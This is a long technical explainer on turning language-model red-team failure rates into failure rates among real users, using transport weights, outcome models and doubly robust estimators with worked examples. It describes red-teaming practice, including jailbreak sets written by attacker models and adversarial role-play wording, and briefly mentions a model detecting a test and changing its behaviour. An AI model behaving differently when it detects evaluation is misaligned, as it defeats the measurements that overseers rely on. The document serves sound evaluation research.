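# Reweighting red-team results to real users when deployment logs have missing fields

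## The two data sets and the failure rate being sought

In red teaming, people, or programs working for them, test a system by trying to make it fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 the practice spread to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Testers send a model prompts they expect to cause trouble, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A grader, who may be a person or another model, then marks each reply as acceptable or a failure.

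The result of a red-team test is usually a proportion. If a model gives harmful replies to 60 of 500 prompts, its failure rate on the test is 12%. Its failure rate among the public will differ, and will probably be much lower, because most people ask about other things. Statisticians face a similar problem when they apply the result of a medical trial to patients who did not take part. They fill in any missing entries in the records, then reweight the trial's participants to resemble those patients. Applying this method to a language model requires two data sets, the red-team prompts and a record of real use, and a precise definition of the failure rate the developer wants to know.

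### Where red-team prompts come from

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three sources of prompts for pre-release tests across the industry: synthetic text, handwritten prompts, and difficult, severe or adversarial prompts that testers picked from real traffic. Two of these appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026. One set consists of challenging production conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. Another set contains jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. Attacker models generated these after being instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that the results from both sets do not represent ordinary production traffic.

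A prompt can be in the evaluation sample because an older model failed on it. The failure rate on these prompts probably differs from the average, even when they are compared only with other prompts on the same topic.

The best evidence on how people outside the large companies build these sets comes from *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners. Ten had reused existing data sets and twelve had created their own, some from scratch and some from people's exchanges with models. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and few worked in industry, so the interviews describe public and academic data sets better than the private ones companies use to decide whether to release a model.

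Reused prompt sets can be repetitive. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, mostly rewords the same harmful actions, and another found similar redundancy in AdvBench, a standard set for jailbreak research. A thousand such prompts carry less information than a thousand distinct ones. Testers also use their own judgment to choose the mix of topics. One interviewee sampled mainly requests for illegal activities, and few about fake celebrity news, because illegal activities seemed more severe. That is a sensible way to prioritize testing, but it means that a topic's share of the test reflects how severe someone thought it was rather than how often users raise it.

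Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts, and typically measured success by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out a harmful reply. Nineteen worked only with single messages, and the other three studied longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and "risk for whom". These omissions make the results hard to reweight, because a prompt written for no particular user has no age group, account history or earlier conversation to compare with a real user's.

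### What the log holds, and the combined table

A deployment log is a provider's record of what users typed and what the model replied, along with any other fields the provider keeps, such as the time, language or account type. It seldom covers all users. For its June 2026 study, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. It removed account-linked identifiers before using them. WildChat, the best-known public log, holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. According to OpenAI, WildChat's compilers offered free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for explicit consent to release the de-identified transcripts. People who accept that offer may well differ from paying customers.

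The log has no outcomes for a model that has not yet been released. The logged replies came from an older model, so grading them would measure that model's failures. With the full text, a developer can run the new model on the logged messages, but reweighting is meant for cases where only the red-team prompts have graded replies.

Stacking the two sources gives one table. The rows below are invented to show the layout. Each row represents one user message and the conversation before it.

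| Source | S | Topic | Language | Account type | Turn | Failure (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 1 | Weapons | English | Free | 1 | 1 |
| Red team | 1 | Self-harm | Spanish | Paid | 1 | 0 |
| Red team | 1 | Fraud | English | Free | 4 | 1 |
| Log | 0 | Cooking | English | Free | 2 | no outcome |
| Log | 0 | Self-harm | missing | Paid | 1 | no outcome |
| Log | 0 | Homework | Portuguese | missing | 3 | no outcome |

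The source indicator S equals 1 for the evaluation sample (the red-team prompts) and 0 for rows that represent the target population (real users' conversations with the deployed model). The four columns after it are the covariates, written X in formulas. A field can serve as a covariate only if both sources record it under the same definition. If the red team and the provider label topics with different classifiers, the two topic columns don't measure the same thing, even if they have the same name.

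The table has two kinds of empty cells. The account type in the last row had a true value that someone didn't record or later deleted. The outcomes in the log rows never existed, because the new model has not answered those messages.

### Defining the target failure rate

Let Y(m) equal 1 if the grader marks model m's reply to a message as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The quantity sought is

R(m) = Pr( Y(m) = 1 | S = 0 ),

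the probability that m fails on a message drawn at random from the target population. A red-team test estimates Pr( Y(m) = 1 | S = 1 ), the same probability for a message drawn from the evaluation sample. Chance enters twice, through the choice of message and through the reply, since a model can refuse a request once and comply with the identical request a moment later.

The same failures give different rates depending on the unit, so the definition has to name one. Suppose 200 users each have five conversations with ten replies each, and 50 of the 10,000 replies are failures, each in a different conversation. The failure rate is 0.5% per reply and 5% per conversation. Per user, it could be anywhere from 5%, if ten users had all the failures, to 25%, if 50 users had one each. Here, "failure rate" means the share of replies that are failures unless another unit is named, which is close to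 OpenAI's practice of counting per message.

Red-team reports sometimes treat a group of attempts as a single unit without saying so. In a multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of jailbreaking the model, the model would fail this test about 63% of the time at n = 100.

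The failure rate depends on the period it covers, because a new tool, a news event or the start of a school term changes what people ask. A rate for March may not hold in September. The rate also depends on the system around the model. OpenAI ran its challenging-prompt and jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production. Even with perfect weights, those results would give a failure rate for the model without safeguards, which ordinary users never use. Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that red teams concentrate on flaws in a model and neglect how models, users and environments interact.

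The failure rate also depends on which of the grader's labels count as failures, and a reader who sees only the headline figure may not know which ones did. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 risky prompts to several models, 100 times each at the least random setting, and had another language model label the replies. When only harmful replies counted as failures, Google's small open model Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B failed 1.3% of the time. When replies without an explicit refusal also counted, the rates rose to 19.5% for Gemma and 1.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Counting gibberish replies as well left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS-20B's to 7.8%. Gemma's failure rate was therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5 times GPT-OSS-20B's, depending on the definition.

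Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give a better example of a well-specified target in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They estimate that each month 4.2% of US teenagers' ChatGPT conversations involving non-suicidal self-injury receive a reply below a stated threshold for empathy and understanding. This specifies the population, product, topic, unit and period. The number is uncertain because the traffic figures come from surveys and assumptions, and the grading model was checked against an expert's labels on only 30 sampled items, matching exactly on 77% of them.

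### Two goals that need a different number

Much red teaming does not need R(m). To prove that a model can give usable instructions for a weapon, a red teamer needs one reproducible example, and the most extreme prompts are the best way to get it. Reweighting would hinder this work because it reduces the influence of prompts that users rarely send, however serious the result. OpenAI likewise distinguishes stress-testing in situations that almost never arise from predicting how often undesired behavior will occur, and considers traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing.

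Giving two models the same prompts removes some sources of error from a comparison, and OpenAI presents its scores for earlier models as a guide to relative performance. But the ranking can still depend on the mix of prompts. If one model is safer on weapons and another on medical advice, the better choice for the public depends on how often people ask about each. The way a test set was built can also bias the comparison. OpenAI says it expected its older models to score lower on the jailbreak set because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models.

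### From a pass rate to a count of failures

Papers often turn a test score into a claim about the world. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of items with a binary result such as pass or fail. They object that benchmark papers present these observed frequencies as probabilities of unsafe behavior, typically without giving a confidence interval or allowing for a change in the kind of prompt. The count is firm evidence of which metric the benchmarks use, but weaker evidence that papers misinterpret it, for which Yu and colleagues cite examples. They also describe their hand-coded totals as indicative. The review found that 143 of the benchmarks (68%) test isolated single messages, which agrees with the interviews.

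They propose saying "observed frequency" instead of "probability", and multiplying the share of prompts that a model does not refuse by the prevalence of that kind of prompt in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts. About 5 in 10,000 prompts in WildChat were of this kind, which gives roughly one unrefused self-harm query per 100,000. The same calculation gives seven per 100,000 for hate and toxicity. Two of the published results do not follow from their inputs. The formula gives about 1.5 per 1,000 queries for violence, not the published 11.5, and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, not the published 1.2. This method is a crude form of reweighting, with topic as the only covariate. It relies on the model refusing benchmark prompts about self-harm as often as real users' messages about self-harm, which is far from obvious.

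Broadwater skips the prevalence step. The paper estimates expected failures as Q × p, where Q is the number of queries and p is the failure rate on the test. Under the broadest definition of failure, this gives 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS-20B. Broadwater assumes independent replies and fixed operating conditions, and adds that the rates hold only for the operating profile under test. Independence matters less, because clustered failures change the uncertainty around the expected count but not the count itself. The estimate is right only if the average query in deployment fails as often as the average test prompt. The 90 test prompts came in equal numbers from 18 risk categories, including fraud, weapons and child sexual abuse. If one real query in a hundred were of this kind and the rest never failed, Gemma's figure would drop from 19,504 to 195.

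The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (April 2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports a similar calculation. The startup Oumi checked the AI summaries above Google's search results on 4,326 searches from a standard factual test and found 91% of them accurate. At more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article puts the remaining 9% at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The figure is about 51 million if every search produces a summary and the test questions are as hard as ordinary searches. Google disputed the second condition, saying that the study "doesn’t reflect what people are actually searching on Google."

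Transport weighting is meant to correct for the difference in mix by weighting each red-team prompt by how common its covariate profile is among users relative to the test. Multiple imputation is meant to keep log rows with missing fields in that comparison. It fills each gap several times with plausible values, and differences between the fillings widen the final margin of error.

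## How transport weights turn test results into a rate for users

A test predicts behavior in deployment only if its prompts resemble what users send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this as one of three minimum requirements for a safety evaluation, along with a large enough sample and results that generalize beyond the prompts tested. Transport weights can correct for a mismatch if red-team prompts differ from users' messages only in ways recorded in the data.

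### A worked example with three topics

Suppose a red team sends a model 1,000 prompts on three topics, and the provider's logs show how often users raise each one.

| Topic | Red-team prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of logs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 100 | 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |
| Health | 300 | 15 | 5% | 30% | 4.5% | 0.15 |
| Dangerous | 600 | 120 | 20% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.0083 |

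The model fails 136 times, so its raw failure rate is 13.6%. Users send a very different mix. To estimate their rate, multiply each topic's failure rate by its share of the logs and add up:

0.95 × 1% + 0.045 × 5% + 0.005 × 20% = 0.95% + 0.225% + 0.1% = 1.275%.

Weighting each prompt by the value in the last column gives the same rate. Each weight is the topic's share of the logs divided by its share of the test. Everyday messages are 9.5 times as common among users as in the test, so each everyday prompt counts 9.5 times, while a dangerous prompt counts as less than a hundredth of a prompt. The weighted failures add up to 9.5 + 2.25 + 1 = 12.75, and dividing by 1,000 prompts gives 1.275%.

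About three quarters of this estimate comes from the one everyday prompt that failed. The estimate would be 0.325% if that prompt had passed, and 2.225% if a second everyday prompt had failed. The 120 dangerous failures, which dominated the raw rate, contribute only a tenth of a percentage point. The weighted result is therefore much less precise than you would expect from a sample of 1,000.

### Deriving the weight

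The same calculation works for any set of covariates X. Because Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the target rate R(m) is the average of Y among users, E[Y | S=0].

1. Split users' messages by covariate profile x. The overall failure rate is the rate for each profile, weighted by how common that profile is among users:

   E[Y | S=0] = Σ E[Y | X=x, S=0] × P(x | S=0).

   This is always true, but the log contains no outcomes for the new model, so the first factor is unknown.

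2. Apply **exchangeability**. If prompts with the same covariates fail equally often in both sources, the red-team rate can replace the unknown one:

   E[Y | S=0] = Σ E[Y | X=x, S=1] × P(x | S=0).

3. Apply **overlap**. If every profile found among users also occurs in the evaluation sample, P(x | S=1) is never zero where it matters, and we can multiply and divide by it:

E[Y | S=0] = Σ E[Y | X=x, S=1] × w(x) × P(x | S=1), where w(x) = P(x | S=0) / P(x | S=1).

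4. The sum is now an average over red-team prompts, so

   E[Y | S=0] = E[w(X)Y | S=1].

Everything on the right-hand side comes from graded red-team prompts, except the weight, which requires the covariates from both sources.

Most of the risk of error comes from Step 2. In the example, this step assumes that red-team health prompts and users' health messages fail at the same average rate, though individual prompts can differ. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, call this a strong and untestable assumption, and say that analysts have to judge it from their knowledge of the subject.

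Overlap applies in one direction only. Every profile that users produce must also appear in the red-team data. The red team can include any number of strange prompts, because a profile that no user produces gets a weight of zero.

Y must also mean the same thing in the test and in deployment, so being part of the test must not itself change the result. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of Hawthorne effects, where people behave differently because they are in a study. Testing a model without its production safeguards, as OpenAI did in some of its tests, breaks this condition. A model that detects a test and changes its behavior also breaks it.

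### Estimating the weights from a combined table

An analyst can get the weights by counting when there are three topics, but counting fails with a dozen fields because most combinations occur rarely or never in a sample of 1,000. Instead, analysts usually use the combined table to estimate how likely a row with given covariates is to come from the red team.

Bayes' rule connects that probability to the weight. It gives P(x | S=0) = P(S=0 | x) P(x) / P(S=0), and the same with S=1. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(x):

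w(x) = [P(S=0 | x) / P(S=1 | x)] × [P(S=1) / P(S=0)].

The first bracket is the inverse of the odds that a row with covariates x belongs to the evaluation sample. The second corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Suppose the analyst stacks the 1,000 red-team prompts with 10,000 log rows. The combined table has 100 everyday prompts from the red team and 9,500 from the logs, so the inverse odds are 95. Multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives a weight of 9.5, as before. With 100,000 log rows, the inverse odds would be ten times as large and the correction a tenth as large, so the weight would still be 9.5.

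*Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) derives these weights in closed form for applying the result of a randomized trial to a specific group of patients. The formula also includes the probability of receiving each treatment, because each trial patient gets only one. Red teamers can send the same prompt to every model, so they can leave this term out.

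In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to tell red-team rows from log rows. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, note that logistic regression or any other well-calibrated classifier will do. Calibration matters because a classifier can label nearly every row correctly and still produce bad weights. If 1% of prompts with a certain profile come from the red team and the classifier estimates 0.1%, their weight will be about ten times too large.

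Two checks on the weights take little work. The first is whether they average about 1, as they should. Dahabreh and colleagues treat a clear departure from this as a sign of poor overlap or a badly specified model. The second is whether the weighted red-team prompts match the logs on each field.

Dividing the weighted failures by the sum of the weights keeps the estimated failure rate between 0 and 1, which dividing by the number of prompts doesn't guarantee. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated a trial of about 200 people within a group of 2,000, where the people who joined differed strongly from those who didn't. Normalizing the weights cut the variance of the estimate from 4.45 to 1.13, and they recommend against using unnormalized weights.

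The choice of fields affects precision as well as bias. The weights need the fields that both predict failure and differ between the sources. A field that differs between the sources but has no effect on failure makes the weights more extreme, which reduces precision without reducing bias. For example, a red team's template might end every prompt with a full stop. A classifier given that feature will rely on it heavily to separate the sources, and the resulting weights will be worse.

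Making the fields match across the two sources can discard information. In *Transporting*, Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) extended the results of a breast cancer trial of 3,871 women to 46,739 women in a national registry. The status of HER2, a protein that affects treatment, was unknown for 53% of the trial's patients but only 10% in the registry. The researchers merged "negative" and "unknown" into one category in both sources. Even then, the two groups differed so much in age and HER2 status that weighting could not fully balance the other fields.

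### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

An analyst can skip the weights and stop at step 2 of the derivation. This means fitting a model m(x) that predicts the failure rate from the covariates, using the red-team prompts, and then averaging its predictions over the log rows:

estimate = (1/n₀) Σ m(xᵢ), summed over the n₀ log rows.

Shi, Pan and Miao (2022), in *Data integration in causal inference*, note that epidemiologists call this standardization or the g-formula, and that it amounts to imputing the missing outcomes. In the three-topic example, using the table of topic failure rates as the outcome model again gives an estimate of 1.275%. The two methods differ only when there are too many profiles to estimate each one separately and the analyst must borrow information across profiles.

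An outcome model is usually more precise than weighting. In the simulation above, its variance was 0.08, compared with 1.13 for normalized weights, but both methods used a correct model. When the outcome model is wrong, its precision is misleading, particularly where red-team prompts are scarce. If the red team sent only single messages and users hold long conversations, an outcome model will still produce a failure rate for the twentieth turn by extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data. With weighting, the analyst could see the problem because the weights would become enormous or impossible to calculate.

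The **doubly robust** estimator combines the two. It starts with the outcome model's average over the logs, then uses the weighted red-team prompts to correct the model's errors:

estimate = (1/n₀) Σ m(xᵢ) over the log rows + (1/n₁) Σ w(xⱼ)(yⱼ − m(xⱼ)) over the n₁ red-team rows.

Suppose the outcome model in the example is useless and predicts 13.6% for every topic. The first part of the estimate is 13.6%. The second part is 0.95 × (1% − 13.6%) + 0.045 × (5% − 13.6%) + 0.005 × (20% − 13.6%), which is −12.325%. The total is 1.275%, which is correct because the weights are right. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst mistakenly gives every prompt a weight of 1. The first part is 1.275% and the second is zero, because the model's errors average out within each topic, so the total is still correct. With both mistakes, the estimate goes back to 13.6%.

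In large samples, the error of the estimate is the average over red-team prompts of (error in the weight) × (error in the outcome model), so it vanishes if either the weight model or the outcome model is correct and stays small if both errors are fairly small. Having two models offers no protection if exchangeability fails, since both then lack the same information.

In the simulation, the doubly robust estimate with normalized weights had a variance of 0.15, much closer to the variance of the outcome model than to that of weighting. Dahabreh and colleagues consider such methods the most promising for applied work. They also warn that when the weights vary a lot and the outcome model is wrong, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than the outcome model alone. Red-team data may well meet both conditions. The weights already vary a lot in the three-topic example, where the largest is more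 than a thousand times the smallest.

Transporting results can be much easier in medical studies. Dahabreh and colleagues applied the methods to a heart surgery trial in which 780 eligible patients agreed to randomization and 1,319 declined. Among trial participants, 17.4% of those assigned to surgery died within ten years. For those who declined, every method estimated that between 18.2% and 18.9% would have died had they been assigned to surgery. The methods agreed because the two groups were alike. For simplicity, the analysis left out the 407 patients with incomplete records, about a fifth of the total.

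### Calibration to summary totals

Classifiers and outcome models need individual log rows. A provider may be unwilling to share these with outside evaluators, but it might publish summary statistics, such as the percentage of messages on each topic. **Calibration** methods weight the red-team prompts to match those statistics.

The best-known version is entropy balancing, which Jens Hainmueller proposed in 2012 for comparing treated and untreated groups. Among all sets of positive weights that reproduce the published totals, it picks the set closest to equal weighting. For n test prompts, it chooses shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize Σ n pᵢ log(n pᵢ), while keeping the weighted averages of the chosen fields equal to the target's. If the provider publishes only the three topic shares, every everyday prompt gets a share of 0.95/100, or a weight of 9.5.

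Weighting to match published totals can give the wrong rate when there are two or more fields. Suppose 10% of users' messages are in Spanish and 10% are dangerous, and the provider publishes only these two figures. The red team wrote 250 prompts for each combination of language and danger, so the two fields are unrelated in the test. Matching the published totals keeps them unrelated, which makes dangerous Spanish messages 1% of the weighted sample. If half of all dangerous messages are actually Spanish, the true share is 5%. If the model fails on 40% of dangerous Spanish messages and never on anything else, the estimated failure rate is 0.4%, while the true rate is 2%. Publishing the share of messages that are both dangerous and Spanish would fix this.

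Sheng and colleagues explain that the published totals are enough for entropy balancing to give the right answer in large samples if either the failure rate or the logarithm of the true weight is a linear function of the matched fields. The Spanish example meets neither condition. For cases like it, they propose a method that lets the analyst choose a more flexible formula for the weights, with a statistical test of whether the formula fits. The number of parameters in the formula can exceed the number of published totals by at most one.

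Published totals also have sampling error. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) used simulations to show that methods without individual target data support conclusions only about the sample behind the totals, not about the wider population. Sheng and colleagues solve this by estimating the missing variation from the reweighted source data, which works if their formula for the weights is right. This is a minor concern for AI logs because the extra variance shrinks as the log grows. It is negligible when the totals come from a million conversations and there are 1,000 red-team prompts.

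### One model's rate or the difference between two models

A developer may want to know only whether model A fails less often than model B. This takes weaker assumptions than estimating either rate.

Carrying model A's failure rate over from red-team prompts to users' messages requires E[Y(A) | X, S=1] = E[Y(A) | X, S=0], so the covariates X have to include every predictor of failure that differs between the two sources. Carrying over the difference between A's and B's failure rates requires only that E[Y(A) − Y(B) | X, S=1] = E[Y(A) − Y(B) | X, S=0]. Anything that raises both rates by the same amount cancels out, so X needs to include only the factors that change the difference and vary between the two sources. Dahabreh and colleagues show that under this weaker assumption an analyst can recover the difference but not the two rates.

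Suppose the red team words its health prompts misleadingly and no field records this. A fails on 9% of these prompts and 5% of users' health messages, while B fails on 6% and 2%. Both red-team rates are four points too high, but the three-point gap between A and B is correct.

That example assumes that misleading wording adds a fixed number of points. If it triples both failure rates instead, A fails on 3% of users' messages and B on 2%, and the gap is one point. The ratio then carries over instead of the difference, since A fails 1.5 times as often as B in both sources. Webster-Clark and colleagues note more generally that the fields an analyst needs depend on the scale of the comparison. The second pattern seems more likely for rare failures, because when ordinary messages almost never cause a failure, both rates approach zero and the gap between them has to shrink. A developer who relies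 on the difference to avoid collecting more fields is therefore taking a risk. Dahabreh and colleagues advise including as many predictors of the outcome as possible even when only the difference is of interest, because analysts seldom know what changes it.

The cancellation also depends on giving both models the same prompts. Some red-team attacks adapt to the target model, so each model ends up with its own set of prompts. Webster-Clark and colleagues warn that weighting in medical trials can enlarge existing imbalances between the groups being compared. One of their remedies is to compute separate weights for each group, and this would apply here too.

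### First uses in AI evaluation

These methods are new even in medicine. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2024 for *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (2025) and found 64 studies that transported an estimate to a different population. Of these, 44 mainly developed methods, and only 20 set out to answer a practical question. In nine of the 20, the researchers had complete treatment and outcome data for the target population, which makes it possible to check the transported result against the actual result in that population.

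The most direct use of transport weights in AI evaluation so far is in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers have rated one set of a model's replies, and the developer wants to know the average rating that different people would give to a different set. Some crowdworkers also skip items, perhaps because the content is upsetting. The weight therefore has two factors. The first is the usual ratio, which is how common a combination of rater and content is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. The second is 1 divided by the probability that the rater completes the rating.

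For the outcome model, Guerdan and colleagues add inexpensive ratings from a language model, which they prompt to rate each reply as a person of a given age, race and so on would. These "persona" ratings may be poor imitations of human ones, but the outcome model learns from the human data how much to rely on them.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on one fully artificial data set and two based on real conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, the source conversations came from users asked to discuss controversial topics, and the target conversations had no set topic. In DICES, safety experts had found one kind of harm in each source conversation and several kinds in each target conversation. They varied the size of the shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives averages over these conditions. Coverage is how often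 a 95% confidence interval contained the true value, so it should be about 95%.

| Method | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Recalibrated prediction-powered inference | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
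| Doubly robust, two weight factors estimated separately | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

On PRISM, weighting alone was off by 25 points, while the unweighted average was off by about one. This is probably partly because Guerdan and colleagues did not normalize the weights in this comparison. Weights averaging 1.4 instead of 1 would inflate a rating of 60 to 84. The weights also depended on the text of each exchange, which the researchers had compressed to 15 numbers. Estimating each factor of the weight separately and dividing one by the other compounds the errors. The best method in the table avoids this by fitting the whole weight in one step.

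Prediction-powered inference, the basis of the fourth method, combines a few human labels with many machine predictions. Standard versions assume that the labeled and unlabeled items come from the same population. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing versions have no general way to handle covariate shift, and it proposes estimators that can handle it. In Guerdan and colleagues' results, an older version without recalibration had a coverage of 3% or less on all three data sets, which shows why such estimators are needed.

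These results support doubly robust methods over simple weighting, but they don't show that red-team results can predict failures among users. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5, and the researchers created the shifts themselves, so they knew that exchangeability held at least roughly. The method also needs the replies that users would receive, because those replies are part of the content to be rated. For an unreleased model, a developer would first have to generate them from logged messages.

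In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study evaluation before deployment more directly. They estimate a fixed model's average error in a new population that differs from the old one, when some outcomes in the old data are missing. Their formula multiplies the transport weight by D/π(x), where D is 1 if someone recorded the outcome and π(x) is the probability that they did. Red-team data can have missing outcomes too. If human graders check every reply to a dangerous prompt but only half the replies to everyday prompts, each checked everyday reply should count double, so its weight in the three-topic example rises from 9.5 to 19.

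Their tests use hospital records instead of chatbots. They trained a model on intensive care patients at one US hospital and estimated its error at three others with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. The main experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. A doubly robust estimator that corrected for both the shift in patients and the missing outcomes had the least bias at all three hospitals. But in overall accuracy, correcting only for the shift worked about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for the missing outcomes worked about as well at another. Results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods. With real outcomes, such as abnormal results on blood tests that only some doctors had ordered, the methods sometimes gave clearly different estimates, with no known true error to check them against.

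Ulichney and Coston also tested their estimator when its assumptions were violated. It performed fairly well under weak overlap. When covariates predicted outcomes differently in the two populations, every method became biased, and the bias grew with the difference. The same happened when a hidden variable affected both the outcome and whether it was recorded.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) bounds how large such a bias can be. The omitted variables might be facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, or features of the text that the numerical summary used for weighting has lost. The bound is a product of five quantities. The analyst can measure two of them, the typical error of the outcome model and the typical size of the weights, but has to guess the other three: how much the omitted variables would improve the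 outcome model, how much they would change the weights, and how strongly those two changes are correlated. In the three-topic example, suppose the omitted variables would remove 5% of the outcome model's squared error and raise the average squared weight by 5%. If the two changes were perfectly correlated, the worst case, the bias could be as large as 5 percentage points, on an estimate of 1.275%. The bound is loose here because most of the outcome model's error comes from dangerous prompts, while nearly all the weight is on everyday ones.

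## When prompts were chosen for reasons the data do not record

Transport weights require exchangeability, meaning that prompts with the same covariates fail equally often in the red-team test and in real use. Red teams don't draw their prompts at random from users' messages, and they don't have to, but whether exchangeability holds depends on why they chose each prompt.

### Four routes into the test set

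Suppose a red team deliberately writes six times as many prompts about dangerous topics as about everyday ones, and within each topic its prompts resemble users' messages. The sample is badly skewed, but weighting by topic removes the skew because the red-team data and the deployment logs both record topic.

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives a general test for when this works. The analyst draws a diagram of the variables, including the source indicator S and the outcome Y, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. The selected sample gives the right failure rate for each covariate profile if and only if the covariates X block every path between S and Y. Comparing only rows with the same value of a variable usually blocks the paths that run through it. If a path stays open, no method can recover the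 rate without further assumptions, however many prompts the red team collects.

A second theorem applies when the analyst also has unbiased data on some variables from the whole population, which the logs provide here. If those variables block the paths, the analyst can average the sample's failure rates over the population's mix of profiles, which is the same calculation as transport weighting.

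The table applies the test to four reasons for including a prompt.

| Reason the prompt is in the test | Path between S and Y | Do weights on X work? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its topic, which both sources record | S ← topic → Y | Yes | None needed |
| A trait that no field records | S ← trait → Y | No | Record the trait in both sources |
| The tested model failed on it | S ← Y | No | Use known probabilities of keeping failures and passes |
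| An earlier model failed on it | S ← earlier failure ← difficulty → Y | No | Record the earlier model's result in both sources |

Recording more fields usually helps, but weighting by an extra field can also create bias. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains a listed keyword or has an odd format. The red team picks prompts by keyword, and only odd formats make the model fail. If keywords and formats are unrelated, the two sources fail equally often overall. But a flagged message without a keyword must have an odd format, and such messages make up a larger share of flagged user messages than of flagged red-team prompts. Flagged user messages therefore fail more often, and weighting by the flag creates a bias that wasn't there before. In the diagram, the arrows from keyword and format meet at the flag, so comparing rows with the same flag opens the path between them.

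### Wording that no field records

Suppose 90% of the red team's prompts on dangerous topics use adversarial wording, such as role-play or an invented emergency, while only 2% of users' messages on those topics do. In both sources, the model fails on 22% of adversarially worded prompts and 2% of plain ones. The failure rates on dangerous topics are then:

- Red team: 0.90 × 22% + 0.10 × 2% = 20%
- Users: 0.02 × 22% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.4%

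Weighting by topic gives every dangerous prompt the same weight, so the mix of wording doesn't change and the estimate stays at 20%, more than eight times the true rate. If dangerous messages make up 0.5% of traffic, the developer will expect 100 such failures per 100,000 messages but see 12.

The usual checks would not reveal this, because the weights average 1 and the weighted prompts match the logs on every recorded field. A larger test narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

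A developer could fix the bias by running the same wording classifier on both sources and adding its label to the covariates. Within the dangerous topics, each adversarial prompt would then get a relative weight of 0.02/0.90, or about 0.02, and each plain prompt 0.98/0.10, or 9.8. The estimate would be right on average but imprecise, because only 60 of the 600 dangerous prompts have plain wording and about one of those fails. One more or one fewer failure among those 60 would move the estimate by 1.6 percentage points.

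The red-team rate can also be too low. A tester's blunt request for something harmful may be easy to refuse, while users add a personal story to the same request or make it after a long conversation, and that context may make the model more likely to comply.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and had another language model rewrite each one 25 times. The rewrites were non-adversarial and meant to resemble different users asking for the same thing. The researchers then estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful reply.

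Many of these probabilities are too small to measure by sending the model the same request repeatedly. Angell and colleagues instead sampled replies from a copy of the model altered to be less safe. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is the same kind of ratio as a transport weight, applied to replies instead of prompts. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original.

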